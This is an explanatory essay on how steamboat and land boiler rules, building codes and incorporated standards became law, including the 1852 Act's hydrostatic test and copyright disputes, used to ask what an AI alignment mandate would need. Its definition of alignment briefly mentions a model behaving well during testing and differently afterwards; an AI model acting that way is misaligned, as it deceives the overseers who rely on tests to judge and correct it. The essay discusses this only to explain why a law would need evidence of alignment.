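# How boiler, building and aviation codes turned known safety techniques into law, and what an AI alignment mandate would need

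## What does it mean to turn a safety practice into law?

A safety code is a written set of technical rules for making or using something safely. Codes cover the thickness of a steam boiler's shell, the width of the stairs in an office block and the checks that engineers run on an airliner's software. A code is legally binding only once a law adopts it. Governments often adopt a code years after careful engineers began working the way it describes, because some of their competitors still don't.

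Something similar may happen with artificial intelligence. Suppose researchers found a dependable way to make an advanced AI system do what its makers intend. Some companies would use it at once, but others might not, because they found it slow or expensive or feared that a rival would overtake them while they applied it. Could the law require them to use it, as it required boiler makers to build to a common code?

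An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. The last condition matters for any law because a model could behave well during a test and differently afterwards, and so pass without being aligned. Some writers use the word more loosely, for AI that serves human values in general. An alignment mandate is a law that requires AI developers either to use a particular alignment technique or to show that their models are aligned.

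People who worry about advanced AI disagree about where the danger mostly lies. *AGI Ruin*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, places it in the engineering, arguing that there are "deep technical obstacles" to giving smarter-than-human systems the right goals and that the field is not on track to overcome them. Other researchers now think the technical work is mostly done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The article disputes their optimism, but if they are right, much of the remaining danger would come from companies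 and governments that fail to use the techniques researchers already have.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates the two worries without choosing between them. His "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, and nobody can choose them. His "competence profile" is the range of such problems that a civilisation could handle without losing control of its AI systems. Competence depends on safety research, the ability to measure risk, and what he calls capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. One of his examples of restraint is government enforcement.

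An alignment mandate could require all developers to use a technique that one of them already has, but it could not produce the technique. Spreading a technique this way matters because, as Carlsmith points out, one developer's caution doesn't guarantee another's. If MIRI is right that the necessary engineering doesn't exist yet, there is no technique for a law to require, and a law that demands proof of alignment would amount to a ban on advanced systems until somebody can supply the proof.

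### From a committee's text to a permit

Philadelphia's building code shows the usual way a safety practice becomes law. ASTM (formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials), a private nonprofit, publishes technical standards, including some for the steel and aluminium used in buildings. The International Code Council, also a private body, writes a model building code, the International Building Code, whose 2018 edition requires builders to follow those ASTM standards. Philadelphia adopted the Council's code as law, so contractors there must follow standards that no city councillor wrote. *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office's official summary of a lawsuit over the standards, describes this process.

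A law or regulation can make a privately written standard binding by naming it, usually without reprinting it. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. But the Congressional Research Service, drawing on a 2018 appeals court ruling, distinguishes incorporated standards that define people's legal obligations from those that serve only as references and have no direct legal effect.

The next step is enforcement. In a typical American city, the building department reviews the plans before it issues a permit, inspectors visit at set stages, and the owner cannot open the building until the department grants a certificate of occupancy. That certificate gives the system most of its force, because the city can withhold it without having to catch an offender or prove harm in court.

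Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 likewise requires federal agencies to use private "voluntary consensus standards" in place of standards the government writes for itself. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Circular A-119), which the Office of Management and Budget revised in 2016, gives the detailed instructions. A standards body qualifies if it lets interested parties take part, keeps any single interest from dominating, gives proper notice, deals fairly with objections, hears appeals, and decides by general agreement, which need not be unanimous.

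An agency may decline to use a consensus standard that is "impractical", which OMB defines to include standards that would be ineffective, or more burdensome or less useful than an alternative. If the agency writes its own standard, it has to report why. Where no suitable standard exists, it may draft one or ask a standards organisation to do so. The agency also decides how much risk the public should bear, a question on which a committee of engineers has no special authority. OMB asks agencies to review each incorporated standard every three to five years, which is reasonable for structural steel but looks slow for AI models, whose makers may change their methods several times in that span.

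OMB refers to checking whether a product meets a standard as conformity assessment, which includes testing, inspection and certification, but also a supplier's declaration that its own product complies. A standard can therefore become law with little evidence of compliance beyond the company's own word.

Incorporating a standard into a federal regulation takes little paperwork. At least 20 working days before submitting the final regulation, an agency writes to the Office of the Federal Register, summarises the standard, files a copy and explains how people can get hold of it (eCFR, *How does an agency request approval?*). The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists techniques, alongside data, criteria and specifications, among the material that an agency may incorporate. An alignment technique would qualify if it had been published, but a method that a company keeps as a trade secret would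 not.

Access to incorporated material has caused more trouble than procedure. By statute, this material counts as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The Office of the Federal Register declined to define the phrase when it amended its rules in 2014. *We Decline to Define ‘Reasonably Available’*, in The Regulatory Review, calls that refusal perhaps the most remarkable sentence in the document.

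### Who owns a standard that has become law

Many standards bodies, including ASTM, fund their work by selling copies of their standards. When a standard becomes law, free copies may reduce those sales, and American courts have debated since 1980 whether the standards bodies can forbid them.

The Congressional Research Service describes a split among the federal appeals courts over whether a privately written code keeps its copyright once it becomes law. In 1980 the First Circuit suggested, without finally deciding, that anyone could copy the Massachusetts building code despite a private body's copyright, because people must have notice of what the law requires. In 2002 the Fifth Circuit heard the case of Peter Veeck, who had posted the building codes of two Texas towns on his website. It held, over the dissent of six judges, that a model code enters the public domain once it becomes law.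 The Second and Ninth Circuits had reached the opposite conclusion in the 1990s, in cases about a used-car price guide and a list of codes for medical procedures. The Ninth Circuit gave weight to warnings from nonprofit bodies that they could not keep writing codes if they lost their copyright when the codes were adopted.

The Supreme Court came close to the question in 2020, in a case about the official annotations to Georgia's statutes. It held that legislators and judges cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their duties, but the ruling did not change the legal status of privately written standards. Courts have since tended to leave the copyright in place and consider whether the copying is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The appeals court in Washington ruled on that ground in 2023 that a nonprofit, Public.Resource.Org, could post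 incorporated standards for free download.

The latest ruling, from the Third Circuit in April 2026, extends the reasoning to a business. UpCodes, a start-up that runs a searchable database of building codes, had posted ten ASTM standards on construction steel and aluminium (LawNext, *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely*, 2026). ASTM sued and asked the court to order their removal while the case went on. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court agreed. The judges thought UpCodes was likely to win on fair use because it aims to give people access to binding law, while ASTM aims to improve industry practice, and because nobody can publish the law without copying it. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) notes that the opinion is precedential, so it binds the trial courts of that circuit.

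The case is not over, because the judges ruled only on a preliminary request. They also had no figure for the share of ASTM's revenue that comes from standards with legal force, which probably matters more than the legal doctrine. Free copies of the law cost ASTM little if that share is small, but if it is large, the ruling takes away money that pays for the next edition. The judges did see one reason to expect limited harm, since ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards and UpCodes shows only the older editions that the 2018 building code incorporates.

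The Pro Codes Act, a bill now before Congress, would let standards bodies keep their copyright in adopted standards if they made them free to read online. Mondaq's *IBR And Fair Use*, by lawyers who support the bill, warns that it leaves fair use unchanged, so a company could concede the copyright, copy the standard and still win in court. Public-access groups object that the bill gives no right to print or download the standards, while some standards bodies object even to free reading. The general counsel of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose privately written boiler code became law, testified that the bill would harm its copyright "materially—perhaps existentially", according to EIN Presswire's *SDOs, Experts Agree* (2026), a press release from the bill's opponents.

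Europe has gone further towards free access. As Kanevskaia explains in *Is it really all about the money?*, the European Court of Justice ruled on 5 March 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and should be free to read. Products that meet these standards are presumed to conform with EU legislation. Some countries have responded by publicly funding their standards bodies and others by turning towards certification, as KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?* reports from Germany. A code for AI would also need funding, whether from readers, taxpayers or firms that want a certificate.

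### What the rule demands

Lawmakers who adopt a code also have to decide what kind of requirement to impose. For a stair rail, a prescriptive rule specifies the design, such as a steel tube of a stated diameter, at a stated height, with a bracket every metre. A performance rule specifies the result and allows any rail that withstands a stated force without coming loose. A process rule specifies how the work is done and documented. For example, a qualified engineer must calculate the load, a colleague must check the calculation, and the firm must keep both signatures on file.

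An inspector can check a rail against a prescriptive rule with a tape measure, but the rule excludes better rails made of other materials. A performance rule allows them, provided that someone has a test that resembles a real fall. Process rules suit products too complicated to test exhaustively, such as aircraft software, for which aviation authorities accept the process standard DO-178C as one way of meeting their requirements. But a firm can keep perfect records under a process rule and still build a bad rail.

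OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, though it recognises that many standards mix performance with prescription. It also recommends that agencies consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative means of compliance. In practice, a mandatory standard often lets people either follow the specified method or show that their alternative is good enough.

An alignment mandate could take any of these forms. It could make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use a specific training method. It could set a result they must meet, such as a limit on how often a model deceives its users in tests. Or it could require a documented process for testing and reviewing models, which is closer to what current AI laws require.

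### When is a technique "known"?

People cite boilers, buildings and aircraft in arguments about AI because the law in those fields adopted techniques that engineers already knew. A technique can be "known" in one sense but not another. It may be shown to work, when tests or experience provide evidence that it prevents the failure. It may be agreed to work, when the people whose assent a code needs accept that evidence. And it may be cheap enough to require, when a legislature or agency is willing to impose its cost on everybody in the trade, including the firms least able to pay. OMB's list of what an agency should weigh touches on all three: the protection a standard provides, the fairness of the process that produced it, its costs and benefits, and whether small firms can comply.

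An alignment technique can easily be known in one sense but not another. A company might have evidence that convinces it a technique works but persuade nobody else, because outsiders cannot examine the model. Experts might agree on a technique that does not work, and a committee vote would still move it closer to becoming law. For now, experts do not even agree on how much of the problem is left. Garriga-Alonso and MIRI, for example, give very different answers. Evidence about a technique may also go out of date in a way that evidence about a grade of steel does not, because a method that works on one generation of models can fail on a more capable one.

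Calling a safety technique "known" can include knowing what a developer gives up by using it, and this is the part a law can change. Carlsmith lists as an open technical question how much competitiveness a developer would lose by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible to humans. A developer that does this voluntarily falls behind rivals that don't, but much of the disadvantage disappears if they all have to do it. A law may therefore be able to require a technique that would put a single volunteer at too great a disadvantage. Developers in countries without the mandate would keep their advantage, though, and companies subject to it would probably object on those grounds.

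## What stopped steamboat boilers from exploding?

Exploding steamboat boilers led the United States to pass its first federal safety law for a private industry. Congress enacted a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, then reorganised the inspectors in 1871. Several of the engineering remedies were older than the laws that required them, so the steamboat case shows fairly directly what a law adds to a known technique.

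By the late 1830s a typical boat on the Mississippi or the Ohio had several boilers lying side by side, sometimes as many as seven. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), a draft economic history of the explosions, describes each boiler as a wrought-iron cylinder some 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with a firebox at one end and two flues, the wide pipes that carry hot gas through the water. The water kept the flues from overheating. The pump that refilled the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept up steam at landings to save time, so the water level fell and the exposed iron grew hot and weak. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Rivermen knew that low water was dangerous but didn't know why.

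In 1817, a year after the first deadly explosion on an American steamboat, a panel advising Philadelphia's city council recommended two safety valves on every boat, one of them locked to prevent tampering. It also recommended testing boilers under pressure, as gunmakers tested barrels. The Pennsylvania legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress adopted versions of both ideas 35 years later.

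Alabama required steamboat inspections from 1826 and several other states followed, but each law covered only travel inside the state. Charleston ordered inspections after the steamer Home sank off Cape Hatteras in 1837, killing 95 passengers. Boats moved constantly between jurisdictions, so only the federal government could offer real protection, according to a marine safety history from the U.S. Department of Defense. The Supreme Court had confirmed in 1824 that Congress could regulate commerce on navigable waters, but Congress still had to decide what to require, and nobody agreed on why boilers exploded.

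### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat Helen McGregor burst as it prepared to leave Memphis, and about sixty people died. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, how to prevent such accidents. He sent out two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. That August Ingham read in a newspaper about the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, which had begun its own inquiry by questionnaire because it could not afford experiments. Ingham offered to pay for some experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, listed them and estimated that they would cost about $1,500. Historians generally count this funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

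Between 1831 and 1836 Bache's team disproved several popular theories about boiler explosions, working with a small glass boiler and a larger iron one set in a brick furnace. The team proved that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which ruled out the common belief that hydrogen formed this way caused the explosions. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further, contrary to the theory that the water would flash into vapour at enormous pressure. The team also blew up a boiler in an abandoned quarry by feeding it steam gradually, although western steamboat men thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst one.

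These mistakes mattered in practice because someone who blamed explosions on hydrogen had little reason to care how thick the boiler's iron was, and someone who thought slow rises in pressure were harmless could let the pressure build for hours.

The Institute also examined the equipment. Engineers judged the water level by opening gauge cocks, small taps at different heights on the boiler. A tap above the water released steam, but water under pressure also flashes into steam as it escapes, and it takes experience to tell the two apart, according to a contributor to the gCaptain forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. The thread quotes the historian John G. Burke on the Institute's finding that the taps gave inaccurate readings and that a glass tube was much more accurate if the crew kept it free of sediment. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built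 machines to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

The Institute reported in 1836 and 1837. It recommended a system of inspection and certification, minimum standards for safety devices and crews, and penalties for ignoring them. Congress wasn't interested, and one member thought the government should "attend to its own business". Few people on the rivers learned of the findings, since the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report beyond the instalments in its own journal. Langlois and colleagues date popular understanding of boiler explosions to 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents reissued long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

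### The 1838 Act

On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded as she left a landing near Cincinnati. About 150 people died, though some estimates are higher. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill that January, but the House had refused to act on it. After the explosion the House acted, and Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July.

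The Act made a steamboat's licence depend on inspection. At an owner's request, the local federal judge appointed a "skilled and competent" inspector who had no stake in making steam engines or boilers. The owner paid the inspector five dollars a visit, and the boilers had to be inspected twice a year. The inspector certified whether, in his opinion, they were "sound and fit for use". Congress did not define those words, set a minimum thickness or maximum pressure, or require any test.

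Inspectors were paid entirely by the owners whose boilers they judged. Langlois and colleagues report that inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent, and that even a careful visual check was close to useless without a pressure test. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a Washington University Law Review note, adds that judges knew little about boilers and that most people who did know about them worked in the trade, which disqualified them. It also likens the Act's vagueness to that of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill.

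Congress also tried to frighten owners and crews into being careful. A crew member whose negligence killed somebody was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. If a passenger sued over an explosion, the court had to presume negligence until the owner proved otherwise. On paper, the law was harsher than the one that replaced it, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

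The law reflected little of the Franklin Institute's work. For example, it required the master to open the safety valve when a boat stopped, to keep the steam down. This limited the pressure but did not replace the water in the boiler, and the escaping steam carried more of it away. A bill that failed in 1832 had come closer to the real problem by forbidding crews to raise steam at a stop without an adequate supply of water.

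### The 1852 Act and the hydrostatic test

The steamboat Henry Clay burned during a race on the Hudson in July 1852, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats on board. At least seventy people died. Thirty-three days later, the U.S. Congress passed a 44-section Act that addressed many of the complaints people had been making since 1838.

The new law stopped boat owners from paying inspectors directly. Owners still paid an annual fee of $20 to $35, depending on the boat's tonnage, but it went to the customs collector, and the Treasury paid each inspector a fixed salary. An inspector who took any other payment lost his post and could go to prison. Every listed port had one inspector for hulls and another for boilers, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw them. A boat could not legally carry passengers without a certificate. If the inspectors refused one, they had to give written reasons,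 and the owner could appeal to the supervising inspector but couldn't apply to another board until he had fixed the faults.

Inspectors also had a definite test, the hydrostatic test, in which they filled the boiler with cold water and pumped it to a higher pressure than the boiler would meet in service. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy. If a seam gives way, the pressure drops and the water leaks out, whereas steam at the same pressure would tear the boiler apart.

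The statute's reference boiler was 42 inches in diameter and made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, roughly what western builders already used. Its working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and the inspector had to test it at 165, or 1.5 times that limit.

The stress in the iron follows from a short calculation. Picture a one-inch ring cut from the cylinder. Steam at 110 pounds per square inch tries to force the two halves of the ring apart, and it acts across the full 42-inch diameter, so the total force is 4,620 pounds. Two cross-sections of plate hold the halves together, one on each side, with a combined area of half a square inch. The iron therefore carries 9,240 pounds per square inch. Engineers call this the hoop stress, and the general formula is:

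hoop stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

At the working pressure, the stress in the boiler shell is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. At the test pressure, it is 165 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 13,860.

Good wrought iron breaks at about 50,000 pounds per square inch, so the test was mild for a sound boiler. It was useful for finding bad ones. If corrosion had thinned the plate to a sixteenth of an inch, the stress at working pressure would be about 37,000 pounds per square inch, and the boiler might hold for weeks. At the test pressure, the stress would be about 55,000, and the plate would fail in front of the inspector. A plate worn to an eighth of an inch would probably pass. Riveted seams are weaker than the plate around them, so the real margins were smaller than these figures suggest.

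Inspectors could apply the same standard to other boilers. A 48-inch boiler of the same plate reaches a stress of 9,240 pounds per square inch at a steam pressure of about 96, so that pressure became its limit and inspectors tested it at 144. The rule also applied to old boilers, and an inspector could reject one outright for bad material, shape or workmanship. Plate makers had to stamp their iron with their name and its quality, so inspectors could trace a bad sheet to its maker.

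A yearly cold test couldn't stop an engineer from letting the water run low the next day, so Congress required pumps that could keep the water four inches above the flues whether or not the boat was moving. It also set a $100 fine for letting the water fall below three inches. If an explosion followed, the people responsible could go to prison for up to 18 months. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had proposed in 1817. They also licensed engineers, some of whom had served apprenticeships of only three months.

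Many western owners wanted the change, while east coast shipowners tended to oppose it. Owners even pushed for the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest they did so because licensing moved some of the cost of training and selection onto the government and the engineers themselves, and may have freed each owner from competing with rivals who hired unqualified men. In return, Congress also dropped the presumption of negligence, which helped the owners.

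### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 Act also required an automatic defence against overheating, but this part of the law went badly. The Treasury chose the Evans Patent Safety Guard. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) reconstructs the device's history from the Steamboat Inspection Service's correspondence.

The guard used a fusible alloy, a mixture of metals that melts at a chosen temperature. When the boiler grew too hot, the alloy melted and set off a warning. French law already required such alloys in steamboat boilers when the Franklin Institute tested them in the 1830s. The Institute found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the mixture, which made it a less reliable safeguard. Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube so that the heat would reach it but the pressure would not. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor and the son of the engine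 pioneer Oliver Evans, worked on similar devices from 1832 and had perfected his guard by 1850.

One of the guard's enthusiastic supporters was Captain Thomas Haldeman, who saw the steamboat Knoxville blow up near his own boat at New Orleans in December 1850. He wrote that the Knoxville's engineer had refused that same day to buy Evans's pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. Haldeman wanted a federal law requiring the guard on every steamboat, and said he would happily stand over a set of boilers fitted with one and defy anybody to blow them up.

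Congress required fusible alloy on the flues, though it did not name Evans. On the outermost boilers, the alloy had to melt at the temperature of steam at the highest permitted working pressure, and on the inner ones, at the temperature for ten pounds more. For new boilers, the corresponding pressures were ten and twenty pounds above the limit. This left little room for error. Steam tables put steam in contact with water at about 344°F when the gauge reads 110 pounds and about 350°F when it reads 120. An alloy that melted six degrees too low could let steam out of a sound boiler, and one that melted six degrees too high would delay the warning.

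The Treasury pressed ahead and had put guards on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. From 1854 the chemist James Booth tried to produce an alloy accurate enough for them. Bernhardt writes that the guard "apparently did not work well". Engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances", and resented losing control of the boiler to a machine. Officials liked the guard for the same reason, since they saw it as insurance against careless or incompetent engineers. The dispute became public in 1859, and by the early 1860s the engineers had ended the guard's use.

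The engineers may have been protecting their status, but they could still have been right about the alloy. The guard had scientific backing, a government sponsor and a statute requiring it, but it still depended every day on men who thought it a nuisance. The hydrostatic test required much less of them, because an inspector could finish it in one visit and see whether the boiler held or leaked.

### How much did the 1852 Act achieve?

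In 1966, Burke described an unregulated steamboat industry that failed and was then brought under increasingly enlightened federal law. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848. Langlois and colleagues call Burke's version "a kind of Whig history" and object that nobody had checked whether the unregulated system really was failing. Traffic on the western rivers was growing enormously, so the number of explosions could rise even while each journey became safer.

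Denault's dissertation corrected newspaper and government counts of explosions against shipping directories and compared them with estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled. On these figures, there were about 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825, 0.022 in 1837, before any federal law, and 0.0056 in 1851, the year before the stronger Act. The rate fell 93% over the whole period, though the early figures rest on a handful of accidents.

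Better equipment explains part of the decline. The "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat stood at a dock, came into wide use shortly before 1852. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron in boiler heads at about the same time. Ownership may also have mattered. The share of boats with five or more owners fell from about 31% in 1840 to 14% in 1860, and an owner with a larger stake has more reason to supervise the crew.

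To separate the effect of the laws from this trend, the study ran a regression on the logarithm of the explosion rate, with controls for a steady change over time, the average age of the fleet and how heavily the boats were loaded, and a variable marking the years 1853 to 1860. A similar variable for the 1838 Act showed no significant effect. The raw rate roughly halved in the five years after 1838, but it was already dropping quickly and would have done much the same without a law. The study doesn't print the regression for the 1838 Act, so a small effect remains possible.

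The coefficient for the 1852 Act is −1.049. Because the regression uses logarithms, this means the rate was about 65% lower than it would otherwise have been (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). The standard error implies a range of roughly 34% to 81% for this reduction. The estimated reduction in deaths is larger, about 83%, but a few great disasters dominate the death figures and the model fits them poorly. A Poisson model, which is designed for counts, also gives a large and statistically significant effect on both the rate and deaths.

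The draft paper also tests other start dates to check whether the drop belonged to 1852. Variables starting in 1848 or 1850 had no significant effect, and those starting in 1854 or 1856 had weaker effects. A Chow test then checks whether the same equation fits the years before and after the change. The draft gives a test statistic of 5.31, but the sums printed beside it work out at about 3.9. That is still above the critical value of 2.71, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. The post-law equation is weak, however, because it estimates four coefficients from nine years of data.

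The number of explosions also fell, even though traffic grew by more than 70%. Multiplying the draft's rates by its mileage figures gives 103 explosions on the western rivers in the eight years up to 1852 and 47 in the eight years after. There were 16 explosions in 1852 and five in 1853.

The paper also projects the pre-law trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. The projection gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853, but only 42% below it by 1860. If the projected trend had continued, it would have reached the actual 1853 rate in about 1864. On that reading, the improvement was already coming and the Act brought it forward by around a decade. This would still have saved many lives, but it's a smaller achievement than making a failing industry safe.

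It is harder to say how much credit the hydrostatic test deserves. Langlois and colleagues single it out as the likely cause of the drop, but their regression has one variable for the whole Act, which introduced the test, the licences, the gauges, the salaried inspectors and the Evans guard almost together, so it can't separate their effects. Boats were also adopting the doctor pump just before the law required an adequate supply of water in port, which makes the law's own effect harder to isolate. I expect a law to work partly by pushing the slowest owners to fit what the others already had, and these figures don't rule that out.

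The paper's introduction suggests that federal research on boilers may have done more for safety than federal regulation did. The regressions give this little support, because they show no significant break at 1850, just after the Patent Office spread the Institute's findings. Knowledge might spread too gradually to produce a break, but the research had been in print since 1836, and for most of the period before 1852 neither the 1838 inspectors nor most of the men running the boilers were using it.

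### The Sultana and the 1871 Act

Enforcement was uneven from the start. In 1853 *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter to Scientific American, complained that the new administration had replaced competent supervising inspectors with political appointees. The writer had heard that the supervisors in two districts did not know how to stop a steamboat's engines. The magazine's own article *Steamboat Inspectors* called the New York inspectors too lenient with owners.

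The worst disaster happened under the stronger law. In April 1865 the Sultana was carrying more than 2,400 people up the Mississippi, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prison camps, when its boilers exploded near Memphis. One careful estimate puts the death toll at over 1,700, and the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts it at more than 1,500. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that a boilermaker had refused to patch one of the boilers without a more thorough repair, then gave in under pressure from the crew. The boat was also carrying far more people than it was built for.

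The 1852 Act already gave inspectors power to order repairs between annual tests, and it penalised masters who took on more passengers than their certificate allowed. So Congress needed people who would apply the existing rules more than it needed stricter ones.

The 1871 Act dealt mainly with that. It extended licensing from engineers and pilots to captains and chief mates, updated the boiler specifications and gave the inspection service a single head. Under the old law, nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to try to keep the local boards consistent. *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, the later codification of these laws, gives the job to one supervising inspector-general, paid $3,500 a year, who had to "produce a correct and uniform administration" of the inspection laws. Langlois and colleagues' figures end in 1860, so they can't show whether he succeeded. The Coast Guard took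 over the service's work permanently in 1946 and still traces its authority over marine safety to the 1871 Act.

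## How did the ASME boiler code become law?

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land, which powered factories, sawmills and threshing machines. According to "Boiler Explosions", an 1869 *Scientific American* article, land boilers outnumbered those afloat by hundreds to one, and the states barely supervised them. American engineers did not publish the code that the states eventually adopted until 1915. By then France had tried fixing boiler dimensions by law, while Britain had left safety to owners and later to insurers. The historian Fressoz compares the results in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*.

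### French formulas and British insurers

Although no boiler had yet caused an accident in France, the interior minister banned high-pressure steam engines near homes in 1823 after hearing of explosions in England and the United States. In practice, the ban kept the engines out of cities. Industrialists objected, and the Academy of Sciences worked out a compromise. Its commission, which included the scientists Laplace and Ampère, proposed a safety valve beyond the workers' reach and two plates of an alloy that would melt if the boiler exceeded its maximum pressure. A mining engineer in each département stamped these devices and inspected the boilers once a year.

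France could act this early because it had only about two hundred steam engines. Britain already had thousands of boilers in 1817, when Parliament rejected a bill to regulate those on steamboats. Applying a standard to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have given their owners an unfair advantage. British owners also argued that steam technology was changing too fast for fixed rules, and that they had the strongest interest in preventing explosions because their own factories would be destroyed.

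In 1828 a French official circular gave a formula for the minimum thickness of a boiler's plates. Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that defined the legal shape of a technical object:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the plate thickness, d the boiler's diameter and n its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. The formula uses n − 1 because the outside air pushes back with one atmosphere. If d is in centimetres and t in millimetres, a boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needs plate 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 mm thick.

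Fressoz doesn't state the units, but these fit the safety factor of ten he reports, under which a new boiler should in theory hold ten times its working pressure. Only 7.2 of the 10.2 mm depend on the pressure. At 7.2 mm, the hoop stress would be about 4,100 pounds per square inch, roughly a twelfth of what good wrought iron can bear. The other 3 mm allowed for corrosion. By the same formula, the reference boiler in the American steamboat act of 1852 would have needed plates about 17 mm thick, but Congress accepted a quarter of an inch, or 6.4 mm.

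The thick plates made up for light inspection. French engineers visited once a year, looked only at the outside of the boiler and mostly checked that the required devices were there. Some manufacturers thought the rules made boilers more dangerous. The Société Industrielle de Mulhouse refused to apply the 1828 decree strictly, partly because nobody could check whether the second safety valve had stuck once it was locked. A French manual of 1830 objected that compliance gave owners legal protection, although most accidents came from poor maintenance.

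In Britain, Manchester industrialists founded the Manchester Steam Users Association in 1854, hoping to prevent explosions before the government stepped in. Its leader, the engineer William Fairbairn, thought the quality of the metal mattered more than its thickness, and the association recommended a safety factor of five. It offered members five visits a year from an engineer but no insurance, because Fairbairn feared that insured owners would become careless. The association never attracted many members. In 1859 its chief engineer left to found an insurance company, which insured more than 10,000 boilers by 1865.

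Fairbairn's fear seems to have been misplaced, because the insurers paid for a great deal of inspection. The new company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and three to insure it. Its inspectors went inside the boiler, tracked corrosion from one visit to the next and proposed repairs. Older boilers cost more to insure. Insurers also lobbied to make owners liable for explosions, since liable owners had more reason to buy a policy. French mining engineers tended to blame workers for explosions, which drew attention away from the engineers' own inspections.

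In the 1860s French and British boilers exploded about equally often, at around six a year for every 10,000 boilers, although the French used a much larger safety factor. The rate for British boilers under an insurer's inspection was about two. Some of that gap probably reflects the kind of owner who bought insurance. But the total number of British explosions also fell in the 1870s as insurance spread and the use of steam grew, and a mere sorting of careful owners from careless ones would not have produced that. Fressoz's figures for 1882–92 allow a wider comparison:

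| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per 10,000 boilers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The British figures rest on insurers' estimates, because nobody counted all the country's boilers. Insurers covered about half of them in the 1880s. If the insured half still exploded at a rate of about two, the uninsured half must have exploded at nearly eight, well above the French average. French law set a minimum for everyone, whereas the British system worked better for those who paid for it and left the rest exposed.

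Fressoz concludes that the French rules set a baseline and probably sped up improvements, but that the insurers controlled the risk better because they had more resources. He thinks the outcome also depended on where boilers were used and how much political pressure their owners faced.

France abolished the thickness rule in 1865 under pressure from industrialists who said it held them back, though boiler makers had blamed their high prices on expensive coal and iron and on the larger scale of British workshops. The rule may even have encouraged a better design, the water-tube boiler, because it required very thick plate for a wide boiler but not for a narrow tube. The French engineer Julien Belleville developed this type after 1850 and advertised it as explosion-proof. An 1880 decree required a yearly inspection inside and out but did not specify who should carry it out, and owners' associations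 on the Manchester model took over much of the work.

### Why American states refused to legislate

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the British model of boiler insurance to the United States when it opened in Connecticut in 1866. American boiler insurers spent about half their premium income on inspection, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper written for the industry's fiftieth anniversary. Fitch warned that an insurer who economised on inspection risked a disproportionate rise in losses. The yearly figures he reprints show that inspectors recorded 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous.

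Insurance did not bring the American explosion rate down to British levels, which Fressoz attributes to a lack of customers. Fitch's account of the costs suggests why customers were scarce where insurance was most needed. An inspector in the densely populated north could visit many boilers in the time it took one in the south or west to travel between a few. Sawmill boilers also had a worse accident record than those of power companies, partly because their owners maintained them poorly. Hartford counted 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking shops accounted for 47 of the explosions, more than any other trade.

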